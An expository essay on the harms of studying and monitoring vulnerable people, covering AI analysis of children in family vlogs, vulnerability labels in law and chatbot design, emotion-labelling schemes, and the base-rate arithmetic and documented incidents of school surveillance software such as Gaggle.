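The formula assumes that each frame is a separate random draw from the whole year. A checker might find it easier to look at 24 frames from each of 100 videos, but frames from the same video are correlated. A birthday party video will show children almost throughout, so its twentieth frame adds little information to the first few. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of frames per video and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ were 0.3, the margin for those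 2,400 frames would widen from 2 points to about 5.6. Spreading the same number of frames over all the videos would avoid most of the problem.

A sample is also bad at finding rare events. If a year's footage contained one 30-second scene of partial nudity, a random sample of 2,400 frames would miss it about four times in five. Finding every such scene would require searching all the footage, which would produce a list of the moments that most need protection.

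A sample also could not establish one sibling's working hours. A person could compare siblings' shares of screen time by noting who appears in each frame, but this would mean keeping records on individual children and would not measure working time. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch labour ministry (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, 2025) points out that rehearsals and retakes also take time and do not always show in the finished video. Even software that examined every frame could miss this work. The ministry is considering whether to rely on hours declared by parents or to assume a fixed amount of preparation time.

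### Pew's count of children on YouTube

A much larger study relied on people rather than computer vision to find children in videos. In *A Week in the Life of Popular YouTube Channels*, Van Kessel, Toor and Smith (2019) of the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, looked at what channels with at least 250,000 subscribers posted in the first week of 2019. They used machine learning only to pick out the English-language videos. Three crowd workers coded the content of each of 37,079 videos, including whether a child who looked younger than 13 took part.

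The crowd workers sometimes disagreed, so Pew combined their answers in whichever way best matched its own staff's coding of 250 test videos (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2019). For some items one "yes" was enough, while for others all three workers had to agree.

Only about 2% of the videos featured a young child. These averaged 297,574 views in their first week, compared with 97,081 for the rest. A few hits raised the averages, but the medians differ even more proportionally, at 56,527 and 13,794. The videos with children were reaching large audiences, but this does not prove that children attract viewers, because the channels that featured them also had more subscribers, 1.8 million on average compared with 1.2 million.

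The study needed about 111,000 human answers to the question about children, less than a tenth of the number of frames in the four-channel example. That was enough because people answered one question about each video as a whole, but it also means the answers don't show how many minutes a child was on screen. The ages are guesses from appearance, and the data cover one week in 2019.

Van Kessel and colleagues also listed the five most-viewed videos in several categories. Those that featured a child and were aimed at a general audience came largely from parenting and family vlogs, and some introduced new babies. The Dutch team, whose software was far more intrusive, planned to name nobody. Avoiding AI therefore does not guarantee less exposure, since a study that counts videos by hand can still direct readers to a particular family.

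### What officials needed to know

In the Netherlands, a child under 13 may perform in commercial online videos only with an exemption from the Labour Inspectorate. In June 2026 the responsible minister, Thierry Aartsen, announced a plan to treat commercial online content featuring anyone under 16 as illegal child labour, but had not decided exactly what it would cover, according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't to ban kidfluencers* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet wil verbod op kindreclame op sociale media* (2026) reported that detailed plans would follow in the autumn. In the United States, Illinois requires vloggers to put money in trust for children who feature heavily in their paid videos. Minnesota bans such work for children under 14. California, Montana and Utah have passed related laws, as Edmund (2025) describes in *The Coming Wave of Child Influencer Regulation*.

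The Dutch proposals relied on rough figures rather than an automated count of children. The December 2025 letter from the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid cites an estimate that 3,000 to 4,000 Dutch children appear regularly in commercial online content, 339 of them on accounts with considerable commercial impact. In the year to May 2025, inspectors granted 1,288 exemptions for child performers, and only ten concerned influencing or vlogging. These figures were enough to show that most families were ignoring the system or did not know about it.

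The obstacles to enforcement were mostly legal. The rules expect an employer to apply for the exemption, but a family vlog usually has no employer. Inspectors could not easily tell when a hobby had become a business, and the fines were small compared with the possible earnings. In one case they could impose only a single €750 fine, for one video, although the family had hundreds of similar videos online. A precise figure for the children's screen time would not have removed any of these obstacles.

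Even proving that a family had broken a limit might take very little data. Dutch rules for child performers allow six working days a year up to the age of six, and 24 days from seven to twelve. The 2025 letter proposed to apply these limits to vlogs in principle. Seven videos filmed on different days in the same year would then be enough to show that a four-year-old had worked too much, and under an outright ban, one commercial video would be enough to show a violation.

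American legislators also acted on what people told them. Fortune (2023) reported that the Illinois campaign started with a teenager, Shreya Nallamothu, who had noticed that no law protected these children. Utah's law had the support of Kevin Franke, whose former wife Ruby Franke became famous for a family vlog and later pleaded guilty to child abuse, according to Good Morning America's *Utah joins California, Illinois in establishing safeguards for child influencers* (2025). Such testimony can mislead, because a notorious case of abuse is weak evidence about the average channel. A careful count could correct a false impression, but a sample would be enough.

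Some laws do depend on screen time. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Minors featured in vlogs*, the protections begin when a child under 16 appears in at least 30% of a vlogger's paid video content over 30 days and the videos earn enough money or views. The vlogger has to record how many minutes each child appears and give the child the records. This is less intrusive than outside analysis, since the parents already have the footage and know which child is which, but they have a motive to undercount. A lawyer who doubted their figures could check them against a random sample of frames, at least when the true share was well above or below 30%.

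The larger weakness is enforcement. An attorney told Axios that the Illinois and Minnesota laws let children sue but do not require any regulator to act (*Classic Hollywood laws inspire shields for kids in multibillion influencer industry*, 2024). A six-year-old is unlikely to sue her parents, even with excellent records.

The detector was therefore not necessary for the claim the team wanted to make. The team could have measured the children's share of screen time almost as well from a sample, and the officials working on the rules had more use for clearer definitions and larger fines.

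### Public videos and consent

Martinez Pandiani and colleagues object to treating the public availability of family vlogs as consent to research. The parents agreed to show the videos to an audience, but that does not mean anyone in the family agreed to have software inspect their home frame by frame. The children are too young to consent to being shown in the videos or studied in the research.

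Asking the parents for consent would not solve the problem. They earn money from the channel and could refuse any study that might lead to stricter rules, so a strict consent requirement would let them block evidence about their own conduct. Labour inspectors don't ask factory owners for permission to inspect, and researchers may likewise be justified in studying these channels without permission. But the lack of consent is then a reason to collect as little data as possible.

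The fact that the footage is already online is still a reasonable defence for looking at it, but not a good one for storing new inferences about the child, because those were never public.

Public videos can also become private again. The Minnesota Legislature's *Compensation for Internet Content Creation* gives children aged 13 or older, and adults who appeared in videos as children, a right to have those videos taken down. The duty falls on whoever posted the video or controls the account, and it covers online platforms but not a copy on a researcher's server. A teenager could get every video of her childhood removed from YouTube while a research group still had copies of them all. Deleting the footage promptly is therefore important even if every video was public when the team downloaded it.

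### Comparing the two kinds of exposure

Whether the research repeats the harm depends on who can see the children, for how long and for what purpose, and on how easily someone can find a particular moment in the videos. The study the team planned differs sharply on these points from one that kept detailed records.

| | Family channel | Study as planned | Study that keeps a record of every frame |
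|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Anyone online, often hundreds of thousands of people | The research team | Anyone who obtains the file |
| Duration | Until someone takes the video down | Until the team has its results, with only totals remaining | As long as any copy survives |
| Purpose | Entertainment and income | Evidence for regulation, and academic credit | Whatever the holder of the file wants |
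| Searchability | By channel and title, after which someone has to watch | No published record of individual scenes | By time and by whatever labels the software added |

If the team kept its promises, the study as planned would add little exposure. Most of the remaining risk would come from a leak while the footage was on the server, or from readers working out which families the totals described.

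A record of every frame could expose the children more than the channel itself does, because its labels and timestamps would lead strangers straight to the most sensitive scenes. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues warn that even published findings about sensitive content could serve as a "roadmap" to such scenes. If the researchers lose control of the record, their good intentions no longer protect the children.

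The protection paradox is thus a strong objection to the journalist's request for scenes of partial nudity, but a weak one to counting how often any child appears. To count the scenes of partial nudity, the software would have to find each one, and the team could hardly check its work without looking at the children again, even though the published total might look as harmless as a total for screen time.

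## How labels fix people in a role

A dataset about vulnerable people sorts them into categories, and the sorting can harm them even if the data never leak. Protective rules usually start from a list of groups. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues point out, for example, that applicants for European Union research funding often have to tick a box if they will work with "vulnerable participants" and then outline extra safeguards. The alternative is to ask what a particular person is at risk of, and why.

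In 2009, the philosopher Florencia Luna argued for thinking of vulnerability as "layers, not labels". *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* discusses Luna's example of a woman who is vulnerable because she lives in a country that limits women's reproductive rights, not simply because she is a woman. She is more vulnerable if she is also poor and illiterate. Each of these layers has its own remedy. The label "vulnerable woman" would put her in the same category as a wealthy, educated neighbour and would not show what to change.

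Researchers studying the COVID-19 pandemic in Indonesia, Nepal and Vietnam asked local informants whom to recruit as vulnerable. The informants named groups such as people with other illnesses, healthcare workers and wage workers. *Exploring layers of vulnerability during COVID-19* reports that the stories people told fitted Luna's layers of vulnerability better than these groups, though the groups still helped the researchers decide whom to approach.

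A label can also cut people off from help. Ethics committees have treated people with mental illness as vulnerable to protect them from harm in research. *Shared decision making in mental health* describes how this can lead studies to leave these patients out, which keeps knowledge about them scarce. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* examines one such case, the exclusion of psychiatric inpatients from genetic research in low- and middle-income countries. Some inpatients cannot give informed consent, so committees have reason to be careful. But a diagnosis alone does not determine whether someone can consent, and researchers could assess each patient's ability to decide.

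### Universal vulnerability and the dilemma of difference

The legal theorist Martha Fineman goes further than Luna. In *The Vulnerable Subject*, Fineman (2008) describes vulnerability as universal and constant, and focuses on the institutions everyone depends on rather than on defined groups. A later article, *Universality, Vulnerability, and Collective Responsibility* (2021), adds that no group should be labeled vulnerable. Calling some people vulnerable implies that everyone else is invulnerable, and that invulnerability is the standard to meet.

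The political theorist Alyson Cole objects that a universal notion of vulnerability can hide who is worse off, because it blurs the difference between people who could be hurt and people who already have been. A landlord and a tenant facing eviction are both vulnerable in Fineman's sense, but only the tenant is about to lose a home. A commentary from the University of Galway adds that people who fight discrimination, as in the Black Lives Matter movement, organise partly around a shared identity and draw strength from it.

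Fineman's 2021 article partly answers this problem by accepting that specific harms justify specific remedies, including damages, affirmative action and emergency relief. A court would still have to determine who suffered the harm, so this approach mostly changes the basis of the category rather than removing it. That change can still matter, because "vulnerable workers" suggests that something is wrong with the workers, while "workers whom this company underpaid" identifies who did wrong and stops applying once the company pays.

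Refusing to recognise a group can also harm it. Minow (1990), in *Making All the Difference*, describes San Francisco's public schools in the 1960s, where teachers taught every class in English and children who mainly spoke Chinese fell far behind. In 1974 the US Supreme Court ruled that the schools were denying these children a meaningful opportunity to take part. The decision encouraged bilingual programmes that separated the children from their classmates for part of the day. In the same decade, parents of disabled children were fighting to get them out of separate classrooms. Minow calls this "the dilemma of difference", because a school can stigmatise children either by focusing on their difference or by ignoring it.

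Minow proposes changing the setting that makes a trait stand out. In a review for the *Marquette Law Review*, McMullen (1991) gives the book's example of a deaf child, whose school could teach the whole class in both sign language and speech so that nobody is "different". But the school still has to know that a deaf child has enrolled before it can hire a teacher who signs.

### Situations instead of groups

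The same debate now extends to chatbots that talk warmly, remember earlier conversations and act as companions. One approach to making them safer is to restrict them for listed groups, such as minors or people with psychiatric diagnoses. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that it fails.

Xu and colleagues first object that a list of vulnerable groups never ends. After minors and psychiatric patients come carers, refugees, bereaved people and people who struggle with medical information, and each addition is reasonable. The groups also overlap, as with their imagined 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. If the rules for these groups conflict, the system can apply the strictest one, but then people with more troubles face more restrictions. It can also apply the first rule that matches, which is arbitrary. People also move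 in and out of vulnerability, so someone who was fine in January may not be in March, after a divorce or a diagnosis.

The list starts as a reminder that some users may need more care, but it can also become a label that defines what a user is. The company can then use that label to override her own account of what she needs.

Xu and colleagues propose protecting people according to their "vulnerability situation", which combines the user's condition, the content of the conversation, how the relationship is developing and the design of the product. They describe five types, based on whether the threat is to the user's physical safety, emotional stability, beliefs, control over decisions, or relationships with other people. For example, if a user is convinced that her neighbours are spying on her, the chatbot should acknowledge her fear without confirming the belief.

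Under the paper's proposal, group membership would still raise the general level of caution, but it would not decide the response: "groups indicate where to look; situations determine what to do". The paper considers this general caution indispensable for minors, because thousands of ordinary conversations may teach a child a distorted idea of relationships without any single conversation showing it.

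The proposal would require a system to infer each user's emotional state, mental capacity, health and social circumstances, and to look for signs of coercion or a shrinking circle of friends. Xu and colleagues say the system should infer only what it needs for its response and let each assessment expire with the situation. Users should be able to dispute the assessment, and the system should intrude only in proportion to the danger. With the user who says her neighbours are spying on her, the system would need to decide only that agreeing with her would be unsafe, not whether she has psychosis.

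Even so, a group label can require only one judgment, made at registration. A system that checked every message for all five situations would make 36,500 judgments a year about a user who sent 20 messages a day. The expiry rule limits how long the company keeps these judgments, but it doesn't reduce how closely the system monitors users.

The rule also fits badly with emotional dependence, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge becomes visible only over many conversations. To detect it, a system has to keep the conversations or notes on how the attachment is developing. If the dependence lasts two years, so does the assessment, and a two-year record that a user is too attached to a chatbot is hard to distinguish from a label.

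The paper reports no tests, and Xu and colleagues say that current systems cannot reliably do what they propose. The idea suits chatbots better than welfare offices, since a chatbot already has to read a message to answer it. An agency that assessed everyone's circumstances so closely would have to collect information it had never needed before.

### What software records about a scream

Classifying children's emotions on video involves even more guesswork, because the software can use only the child's appearance. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues considered several ways to do it for the family vlogs before pausing their project. One of their examples is a playful scream.

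Suppose a father jumps out from behind a door and his four-year-old shrieks with delight. The software analyses one frame without sound, in which her eyes are shut and her mouth is wide open. A model puts the probability of fear at 40%, happiness at 35% and surprise at 25%. The dataset entry depends on the scheme the researchers chose. The entries below are illustrative.

| Scheme | Possible record | Effect |
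|---|---|---|
| Binary: positive or negative | "Negative" | The game disappears, along with any doubt |
| Multi-class: one emotion from a list | "Fearful" | The 60% chance that it was something else disappears |
| Multi-label: every emotion that may apply | "Fearful", "happy", "surprised" | The ambiguity survives, but a search for frightened children will find her |
| Continuous: a score from 0 to 1 | Distress 0.8 | The number looks more precise than the guess behind it |
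| Visible behaviour only | "Screaming" | The record makes no claim about her feelings |

Martinez Pandiani and colleagues warn that binary labels could turn a playful scream into a lasting record of "high-intensity distress". A binary label cannot record intensity, so that error would require a continuous score. Their broader point applies to both, because either can record play as suffering.

In their protocol, Martinez Pandiani and colleagues suggest adding an "unknown" category. If the software recorded an emotion only when the model's confidence was at least 90%, it would record the scream as "unknown". This works only if the model's confidence is low when its label is likely to be wrong, and a model trained on adult actors' emotions may mislabel a toddler's with high confidence. The researchers also cite evidence that emotion software misreads the faces of people of colour, including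 children, as "aggressive".

Analysing more footage does not solve this. Random errors partly cancel out in a yearly total, but a model that mistakes open mouths for fear will do so at every birthday party. A good overall accuracy figure can hide such failures. If 5% of the faces belonged to neurodivergent children, and the model were right about half of those and 92% of the rest, its overall accuracy would still be about 90%.

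The choice of target category matters at least as much as the form of the label. Two people watching a video can usually agree on whether a child is crying, but it is harder to say whether she is sad, especially in a prank video, where she may be acting. The journalist wanted to show that the channel exposes the children psychologically. A person could support that by counting the scenes in a sample of videos where a child cries on camera, without claiming anything about what the child felt.

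Labelling nudity involves similar choices, although it looks more objective. A rule could flag every frame in which bare skin exceeds a fixed percentage. A toddler in a swimming nappy at the beach might exceed it while a child in a foamy bath did not, although many people would consider the bath more private. Tags such as "bathing" or "medical" would separate the two scenes, but they would also create a catalogue of the family's intimate moments. Models trained on images of adults may also miss potty training. Lowering the confidence threshold would catch more of these scenes, but would also make more ordinary care look suspicious.

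### From a label to a role

Martinez Pandiani and colleagues call it "narrative fixing" when labels that others chose lock a person into a role, such as the exploited child. This can happen gradually and without anyone lying. For example, a model gives a scene an 80% probability of distress, a researcher leaves out the percentage, a newspaper reports that the child is suffering, and social workers visit a family that did nothing wrong.

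An accurate label can still do harm. A girl who cried on camera at six may not want strangers to know her as the crying girl when she is sixteen. Family vlogs create the same problem when parents spend years presenting one child as the funny one and another as the difficult one. Narrative fixing in research is therefore closer to the harm vlogs do than many other research harms are, because both the channel and the dataset let adults decide in public who a child is.

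How much a study fixes people in a role depends on what it publishes. The Dutch team's anonymous totals would not attach a role to any particular child. The paper gives no example of a child harmed by a research label, so narrative fixing is a plausible risk, but how often it happens is unknown.

Avoiding the word "exploited" when it is true can also do harm. A young adult who wants her share of the earnings from her family's channel may need a court to recognise that her parents exploited her. Keeping the label out of the record to protect her dignity would mainly help her parents, who spent the money.

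### Coached smiles

A measurement can also change the behaviour it measures. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues call this "algorithmic optimization" and suggest that families might coach children to exaggerate their smiles to get good scores from emotion software. Protection would then add to the children's work, since they would have to perform happiness for the regulator as well as the audience.

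The example is hypothetical, since the project never scored anyone's smile. A family would have a reason to coach its children only if it knew about the scores and they affected its income or legal position. A one-off study with anonymous totals gives families little to respond to, but they would have a strong incentive to coach if a platform scored children's happiness to decide which channels could carry advertisements.

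The philosopher Ian Hacking called a related process the "looping effect". In the London Review of Books essay *Making Up People*, he argues that people whom experts classify are "moving targets", because the investigation itself changes them. Laimann (2020), in *Capricious Kinds*, explains this as a feedback loop. People, unlike the quarks in Hacking's example, change their behaviour in response to being classified, sometimes so much that experts have to revise the classification.

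Coached smiles would be a shallow version of the change Hacking described, because a coached child may only look different, and he was interested in people who become different. But a child who spends years learning to display happiness on demand might come to understand her own feelings differently, which would be closer to what Hacking meant.

A similar problem may already affect chatbots. Xu and colleagues observe that users learn which disclosures trigger restrictions, though they give no figures. If mentioning self-harm makes a chatbot refuse to talk, a user in danger has a reason not to mention it, and the system loses the information most important for protecting them.

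Researchers can measure this kind of response when a law sets a numerical limit. Under the 30% threshold in Illinois, for example, parents who wanted to avoid putting money aside could keep a child at 29%. If many did so, researchers would find unusually many channels just below the limit and few just above it. That would be partly good, since those children would be filming less, but they would also lose the money.

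### Which categories survive

Law and public services cannot work without categories. McMullen acknowledges that the label "handicapped" carried a stigma, but it also made a child eligible for special educational programmes. McMullen thinks Minow is too reluctant to admit that some labels are essential. Changing the classroom may make deafness matter much less, but a person with acute psychosis would have trouble taking part in almost any society. McMullen also sees the danger in this argument, since people once defended denying Black citizens the vote as a necessary distinction.

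The criticism applies more strongly to some categories than to others. One important difference is whom the category restricts. In Dutch labour law, the category "child under 13" limits what adults may do with a child's work, whereas a user loses features when a chatbot company labels them vulnerable. Both categories exist to protect someone, but the child labour category is much easier to defend.

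Categories also do less damage if people can leave them. A pupil can leave a language programme once her English is good enough, provided the school checks. Childhood ends on a known date, though proving age online creates other problems. A diagnosis or risk score in an old file may never expire, and the person may not know it exists.

It also helps to classify what happened instead of what someone is like. "Feminicide" describes what a killer did to a woman, which may be one reason some relatives want her name in the count. "Appeared in 40 paid videos" describes what parents did with a child, and the child can use that record to claim money.

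An emotion label in a research file describes a child's feelings based on her face in a single frame. It places no duty on her parents, and she cannot dispute it. If a regulator needs evidence that channels broadcast children's distress, "crying" and "unclear" are better categories than "sad", and neither has to be stored next to a child's name.

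## How searching for rare harm puts many people under suspicion

An AI system may mistake a child's playful scream for fear. When a similar system searches a whole population for a rare harm, its false alarms can outnumber its correct findings many times over, even if it is right about nearly everyone. American schools run such searches on what students type, and care homes and chatbot companies have tried them too.

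### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose a school district has 10,000 students and 100 of them are at serious risk of harming themselves, so the base rate, *p*, is 1%. The district buys software that flags 90% of the students at risk (its sensitivity, *s*) and mistakenly flags 5% of the other students (its false-positive rate, *f*).

The software finds 90 of the 100 students at risk. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 students. Only 90 of the 585 flagged students are at risk, or about 15%. This share is the positive predictive value, or PPV:

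PPV = *sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here *sp* is the share of all students the software flags correctly, and *f*(1 − *p*) is the share it flags by mistake.

Such software usually scores each item and flags it if the score passes a threshold, much as the Dutch team's detector would have accepted a detection of a person only at a confidence of 0.9. A stricter threshold produces fewer false flags but misses more people. The table compares two thresholds, then applies the looser one to a rarer problem.

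| For 10,000 students | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Students missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate 1%, loose threshold (*s* = 90%, *f* = 5%) | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| Base rate 1%, strict threshold (*s* = 60%, *f* = 1%) | 60 | 99 | 38% | 40 |
| Base rate 0.1%, loose threshold | 9 | about 500 | under 2% | 1 |

The better threshold depends on what happens to a flagged student. Finding 30 more students in danger may justify a few hundred more false flags if each one leads to a friendly chat with a counsellor, but it may not if each one brings a police officer to the door.

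The software is as good in the last row as in the first, but because the problem is rare, about 98 of every 100 flags are wrong. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

The base rate also depends on what the school is looking for. Suicidal thoughts are common. K-12 Dive cites a 2023 finding by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that nearly one in three teenage girls had seriously considered attempting suicide. If a fifth of all students had such thoughts, 82% of the flags from the loose threshold would be correct. Planned attacks on schools, however, are so rare that nearly every flag for one will be false. Companies sell the same software for both purposes, so a single accuracy figure for it is of little use.

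A second check can work better than a stricter threshold. Suppose a counsellor talks to all 585 flagged students, recognises 80% of those at risk and wrongly judges 10% of the others to be at risk. That gives 72 correct findings and about 50 false ones, which is more correct findings and fewer false ones than the strict threshold gives. But the counsellor has to question 495 students who were never in danger, and those students lose some privacy.

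### From a scan to a phone call

Gaggle, one of the largest school monitoring companies, works with roughly 1,500 American school districts and about 6 million students, according to Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press. In a letter to three US senators, Gaggle (2021) described its process:

1. Software scans emails, documents, chats and calendar entries on school accounts around the clock, looking for signs of self-harm, bullying, abuse or violence.
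2. A human reviewer reads each flagged item and the text around it, and discards false positives.
3. A second reviewer looks at what remains and decides how serious and urgent it is.
4. Gaggle emails the school about a concern that can wait, and phones if someone seems to be in immediate danger.
5. If nobody at the school responds after three attempts and a child's life appears to be in imminent danger, Gaggle asks the police to check on the child.

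Gaggle told the senators that it did not monitor web browsing, but it has offered that service since December 2023. Other companies do less checking. UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7* reports that, based on the companies' websites, 71% use AI to flag students' activity but only 43% have human review teams.

According to Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report*, the company scanned nearly 6.9 billion items in the 2024–25 school year, or about 1,150 per student. Gaggle's staff read more than 8.7 million of them and passed about one in 18 on to schools. Schools received 482,203 items in total, 26,855 of them by emergency phone call.

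The 8.7 million items amount to more than one for every student Gaggle monitors, and some are diary entries or letters to friends. A school sees only the alerts that reach it, so it may think the search affected few students. Gaggle says only its most senior reviewers can see a student's name, and only when they need to notify the school. That makes the reading less intrusive, but the student still does not know it happened.

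### What reaches the schools

Gaggle assured the senators that its reviewers were there to stop false alerts from going out. The Associated Press tested how well this works in Lawrence, Kansas, where the district received more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. Lurye (2025) reports in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. The principal's office summoned students from one photography class over suspected nudity in their pictures. Gaggle had already deleted the pictures from their accounts, and the students could prove Gaggle wrong only because some had kept copies.

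That still leaves more than 400 alerts that officials took seriously, and they say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Their judgment is also not a clinical assessment, so some of the "non-issues" may have been real. For example, an official may be wrong to dismiss a poem about death as homework.

In Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the district, had at least one alert about them in a year. At the district's arts school, about one in four did. One student there had to explain herself to the principal after writing a short story with a mildly violent scene.

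However good the software is, it can't correctly flag more students than actually have the problem. If 1% of Vancouver's students were at serious risk of suicide, at most one in ten of the students flagged there could be among them. The alerts also cover threats, bullying and other concerns, so the share of justified alerts could be higher.

Districts can adjust what the software looks for. *Schools Are Deploying Massive Digital Surveillance Systems. The Results Are Alarming* (Herold, 2019) reports that Evergreen Public Schools, also in Washington state, received more than 9,000 alerts in about half a school year, 84% of them for minor violations such as swearing. The district switched off the filters for profanity and hate speech. That removes many of the minor alerts but does not help with messages that are hard to interpret. The district sent police to a family's home in the middle of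 the night after one Evergreen student wrote to another, "Tomorrow it will all be over", in a message about a break-up.

### What a flag can set off

Most of the harm from a false alarm comes from how adults respond. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in reply to friends who had been teasing her about her tan and calling her "Mexican". Gaggle's software flagged the joke, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched the girl and kept her in a cell overnight. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Tennessee requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police, so the school had little discretion. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said he wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment".

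Flags from cameras can have similar results. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a review of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, describes a weapons detector at a Baltimore-area high school that mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Armed police then handcuffed the student.

A correct flag can also lead to harm. In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 students, officers told the school board they had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under the Baker Act, which lets the authorities require a mental health evaluation of people who pose a risk to themselves or others. Some of those students may be alive because they were hospitalised. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, says a very high number of children remember the experience as traumatic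 and damaging. The published figures do not include how many of the 72 needed to be in hospital, or how they were doing a year later.

The search can also pick up words that a student decided not to send. *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) describes a student in Marana, Arizona, who was drafting an email to a teacher about a bad grade. He typed a joke about shooting up the school, read it aloud to his mother and deleted it. The principal phoned within the hour, and the school suspended him. Dunn points out that the student had shown the restraint that schools want to teach. His family sued, and the case was before an Arizona trial court in September 2026.

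No court has yet decided whether the monitoring in Lawrence is lawful. Nine current and former students sued the district in August 2025, and in April 2026 a federal judge let their free speech and unreasonable search claims under the First and Fourth Amendments go ahead. She rejected the district's argument that replacing Gaggle with a similar product had ended the dispute, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests*. She dismissed the claims of students who had graduated, because the district no longer monitors them. A jury trial is due in January 2027, as Schneider (2026) reports in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*. Earlier cases offer limited guidance because courts have split on how the rules for school searches apply to digital monitoring, according to Cai (2026) in *Beyond the Classroom*.

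### The leak in Vancouver

Searching for distress also gathers in one place the most sensitive things students have written. When reporters asked the Vancouver district what kind of content set off alerts, it sent them records with links to Gaggle's screenshots. The links needed no password, and the students' names were visible. The reporters could read almost 3,500 documents about depression, suicide, addiction, bullying and eating disorders.

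The district apologised, and Gaggle now requires a login to view a screenshot after 72 hours. Until then, anyone with the link can read what the student wrote. Gaggle leaves the links open for those three days because school staff often receive alerts on their phones late at night and need to reach the student quickly.

The alerts may also have outed six or more students to school staff, because these students had written that they were gay or transgender, or that they were struggling with their gender identity. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had revealed a student's identity to an unsupportive family. The board voted to stop using Gaggle in 2023. *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (Mollenkamp, 2025) reports that Gaggle also stopped flagging words such as "gay" and "lesbian" that year. This prevents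 some outings, but an alert about self-harm can still out a student if it includes the sentence that explains why they are unhappy.

The protection paradox applies strongly to these students. A gay teenager with hostile parents may be in danger mainly because of what will happen if the parents find out, so an alert that tells the parents causes the harm it was meant to prevent. For most other students, the harm monitoring causes is different from the harm it is meant to prevent. Losing some privacy is bad, but not as bad as suicide, so whether monitoring is justified depends on whether it prevents enough suffering to outweigh the lost privacy.

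### The case for monitoring

Most parents, teachers and administrators support online monitoring to detect risks of harm, while students are divided, according to research cited in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*. Ordinary care misses many young people at risk of suicide. *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* reports that in eight American health systems, nearly 80% of the adolescents who died by suicide had received health care in the year before, but only 32% had a visit with a mental health diagnosis.

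A school counsellor in Vancouver told the reporters that three or four alerts arrive each month and that the district contacts parents immediately about half of them. "A lot of times, families don't know," the counsellor said. In Gaggle's letter, high school principal Chris Taylor describes receiving an alert on a Friday evening when the district's computer system was down. Taylor raced to the school with the assistant principal and the police chief to find the family's phone number in paper records. The girl's mother reached her just before she could attempt suicide.

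Some students trigger the software on purpose. A student in Temple, Texas, wrote down concerns about a classmate's strange behaviour, added every swear word they could think of so that an adult would see it, and apologised for the language. In Highline, near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking used Gaggle to communicate with staff. These students used the monitoring to ask for help, and they had some control over it because they knew it was there.

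Gaggle says it helped save 1,088 students' lives in 2024–25. When BuzzFeed News asked about a similar figure in 2019 for *Revealed*, the company said it counted a life as saved if the district reported this or if the student had written a definite plan with a means, time, place and reason. That year it had flagged 52,000 references to suicide and self-harm, phoned schools about 6,000 of them and counted 722 lives saved. Gaggle's later leaflet, *Navigating an Ongoing Mental Health Crisis in Students*, describes the company's five-year total as an estimate.

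If Gaggle still counts in this way, 1,088 is too high to be the number of deaths it prevented. In its letter to the senators, Gaggle cites more than 6,000 suicides a year among Americans aged 12 to 24 before the pandemic. The United States has roughly 55 million people in that age range, so the rate was about 11 in 100,000. At that rate, about 650 of Gaggle's 6 million students would die by suicide in a year without monitoring, and probably fewer, because the rate is lower among schoolchildren than among people in their early twenties. The figure of 1,088 makes more sense as a count of students with a specific plan. Many of them would have survived anyway, but finding them is still valuable.

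### Whether monitored students fare better

In 2023 researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed this kind of software and found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. But school staff and health care providers they interviewed described students at imminent risk whom the school's other programmes would not have found. The following year, RAND researchers wrote in Time that studies had not examined how many at-risk students the software fails to flag, and that no one had documented whether flagged students received care or had a violent encounter with the police.

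*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a 2025 preprint on a competing product, comes closest to an answer. It compares 65 counties where schools used Beacon continuously with 1,236 control counties. The two groups had similar youth suicide rates before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the counties with Beacon. The difference remained after the study adjusted for demographics and region.

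That would be an enormous benefit if Beacon caused it, but there are reasons to doubt that it did. Schools that chose to buy the software may also have hired counsellors or started other programmes. Beacon monitors only students in the schools that use it, so to lower a whole county's rate by 26%, it would have to lower the rate among those students by even more. The economist Benjamin Hansen and co-authors found that returning from online to in-person teaching was associated with 12% to 18% more teenage suicides. If counties with Beacon reopened their schools later, that could explain part of the difference in early 2021. The Beacon study includes a warning that its results are weak evidence of cause and effect. GoGuardian (2025), which sells Beacon, writes "We analyzed" when describing the study, which suggests that it was involved in the research.

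Individual success stories are weaker evidence still. GoGuardian reports that Neosho, a Missouri district that once had a very high youth suicide rate, went four years without a suicide. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* describes a counsellor there who was sceptical of the software at first. But a district of 5,000 students with the national rate for young people would average only about two suicides in four years, and would have none about one time in nine by chance.

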